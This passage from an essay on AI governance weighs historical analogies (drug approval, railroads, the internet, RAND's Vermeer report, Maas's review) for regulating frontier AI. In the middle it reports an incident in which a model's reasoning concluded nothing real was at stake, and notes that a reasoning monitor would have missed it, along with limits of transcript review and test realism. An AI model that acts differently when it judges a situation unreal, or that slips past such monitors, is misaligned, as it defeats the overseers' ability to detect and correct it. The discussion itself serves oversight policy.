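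These cases show that approval can be useful even when it isn't reliable enough to stand alone. Few people would abolish drug approval because of Vioxx. But the later correction worked because the harm was visible, and because doctors could stop prescribing the drug and airlines could ground the planes. AI fits this pattern when the developer hosts the model and its failures are fairly small, but fits badly when the weights are public or the first failure could be a catastrophe.

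The drug comparison also depends on a patient's body behaving the same way during a trial as outside it. Patients do respond to knowing they are being treated, so researchers give some of them a placebo and don't tell anyone who got which pill. AI testers could similarly make tests indistinguishable from ordinary work, but Anthropic still describes building tests that represent how a model behaves in real use as an open research problem.

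Frontier AI has few developers, which gives its regulators an advantage over railroad regulators, who had a few dozen federal inspectors to cover millions of locomotives and cars. Ball, who opposes a single central regulator, agrees that governments can oversee so few frontier companies without a huge increase in staff. Even a small agency could put several examiners in each company, although it would have to compete with those companies for people who understand the models.

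Examiners would also have far better records than railway inspectors, who could not have reviewed every movement of every train. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and training. Software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

The usefulness of records depends on how well they are reviewed. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company also tested a new monitor, designed to read models' reasoning after the event, on the old incidents. The monitor would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

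### What an analogy can prove

Railroads and the internet are only two of many possible comparisons. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them partly because influential people already cite them, and concludes that none is a perfect match. Each suits a different kind of AI:

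- If AI could cause serious, widespread harm, needs large resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, it may suit international controls like those on nuclear technology.
- If its risks are minimal, the internet may be a good model.
- If it is easy to obtain but could be very dangerous, genetic engineering may be closer.
- Vermeer advises caution about copying the way governments handled encryption.

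The railroad and internet analogies help organise the question of how to govern AI, but they can settle little, because someone has to decide how dangerous and how widely available AI is before choosing between them. A person who already thinks the risks are minimal will pick the internet and cite it in support of light regulation. The comparison adds historical detail to that belief but no evidence for it.

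Vermeer also finds that governments have much more trouble controlling things that aren't physical. Railways and boilers are physical, which partly explains why inspection worked for them. Frontier AI is only partly physical, since its chips and data centres are large physical objects but the finished weights fit on a few storage drives.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, including a tool, a brain and a weapon. Maas argues that these analogies influence which problems reach politicians and how courts and legislators treat a technology. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice. The developer may have to pay damages if a court compares the chatbot to a faulty product, but Section 230 might protect the developer if the court compares it to a website that carries other people's posts.

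Advocates can also choose their cases after seeing how they turned out. Tegmark cites medicines and airplanes, while Thierer cites the early internet. A fair test would start with a list of technologies chosen by a rule, such as "every new form of powered transport since 1800", and then look at how governments treated them and what happened. Even that list would leave out inventions that strict rules stopped before anyone had heard of them, and people seldom remember the disasters that rules prevented. The first omission makes strict rules look better than they were, the second makes them look worse, and nobody knows which is larger.

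The best defence of these analogies is that they suggest questions people can then answer with evidence about AI itself. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 suggest asking who pays an AI auditor, and the coupler law suggests asking whether a proposed safeguard already works in ordinary use. The Tay Bridge suggests asking which dangers a test leaves out. Anthropic's missing cybersecurity exercise is one answer to that last question, and it was worth adding whether or not a language model resembles a bridge.
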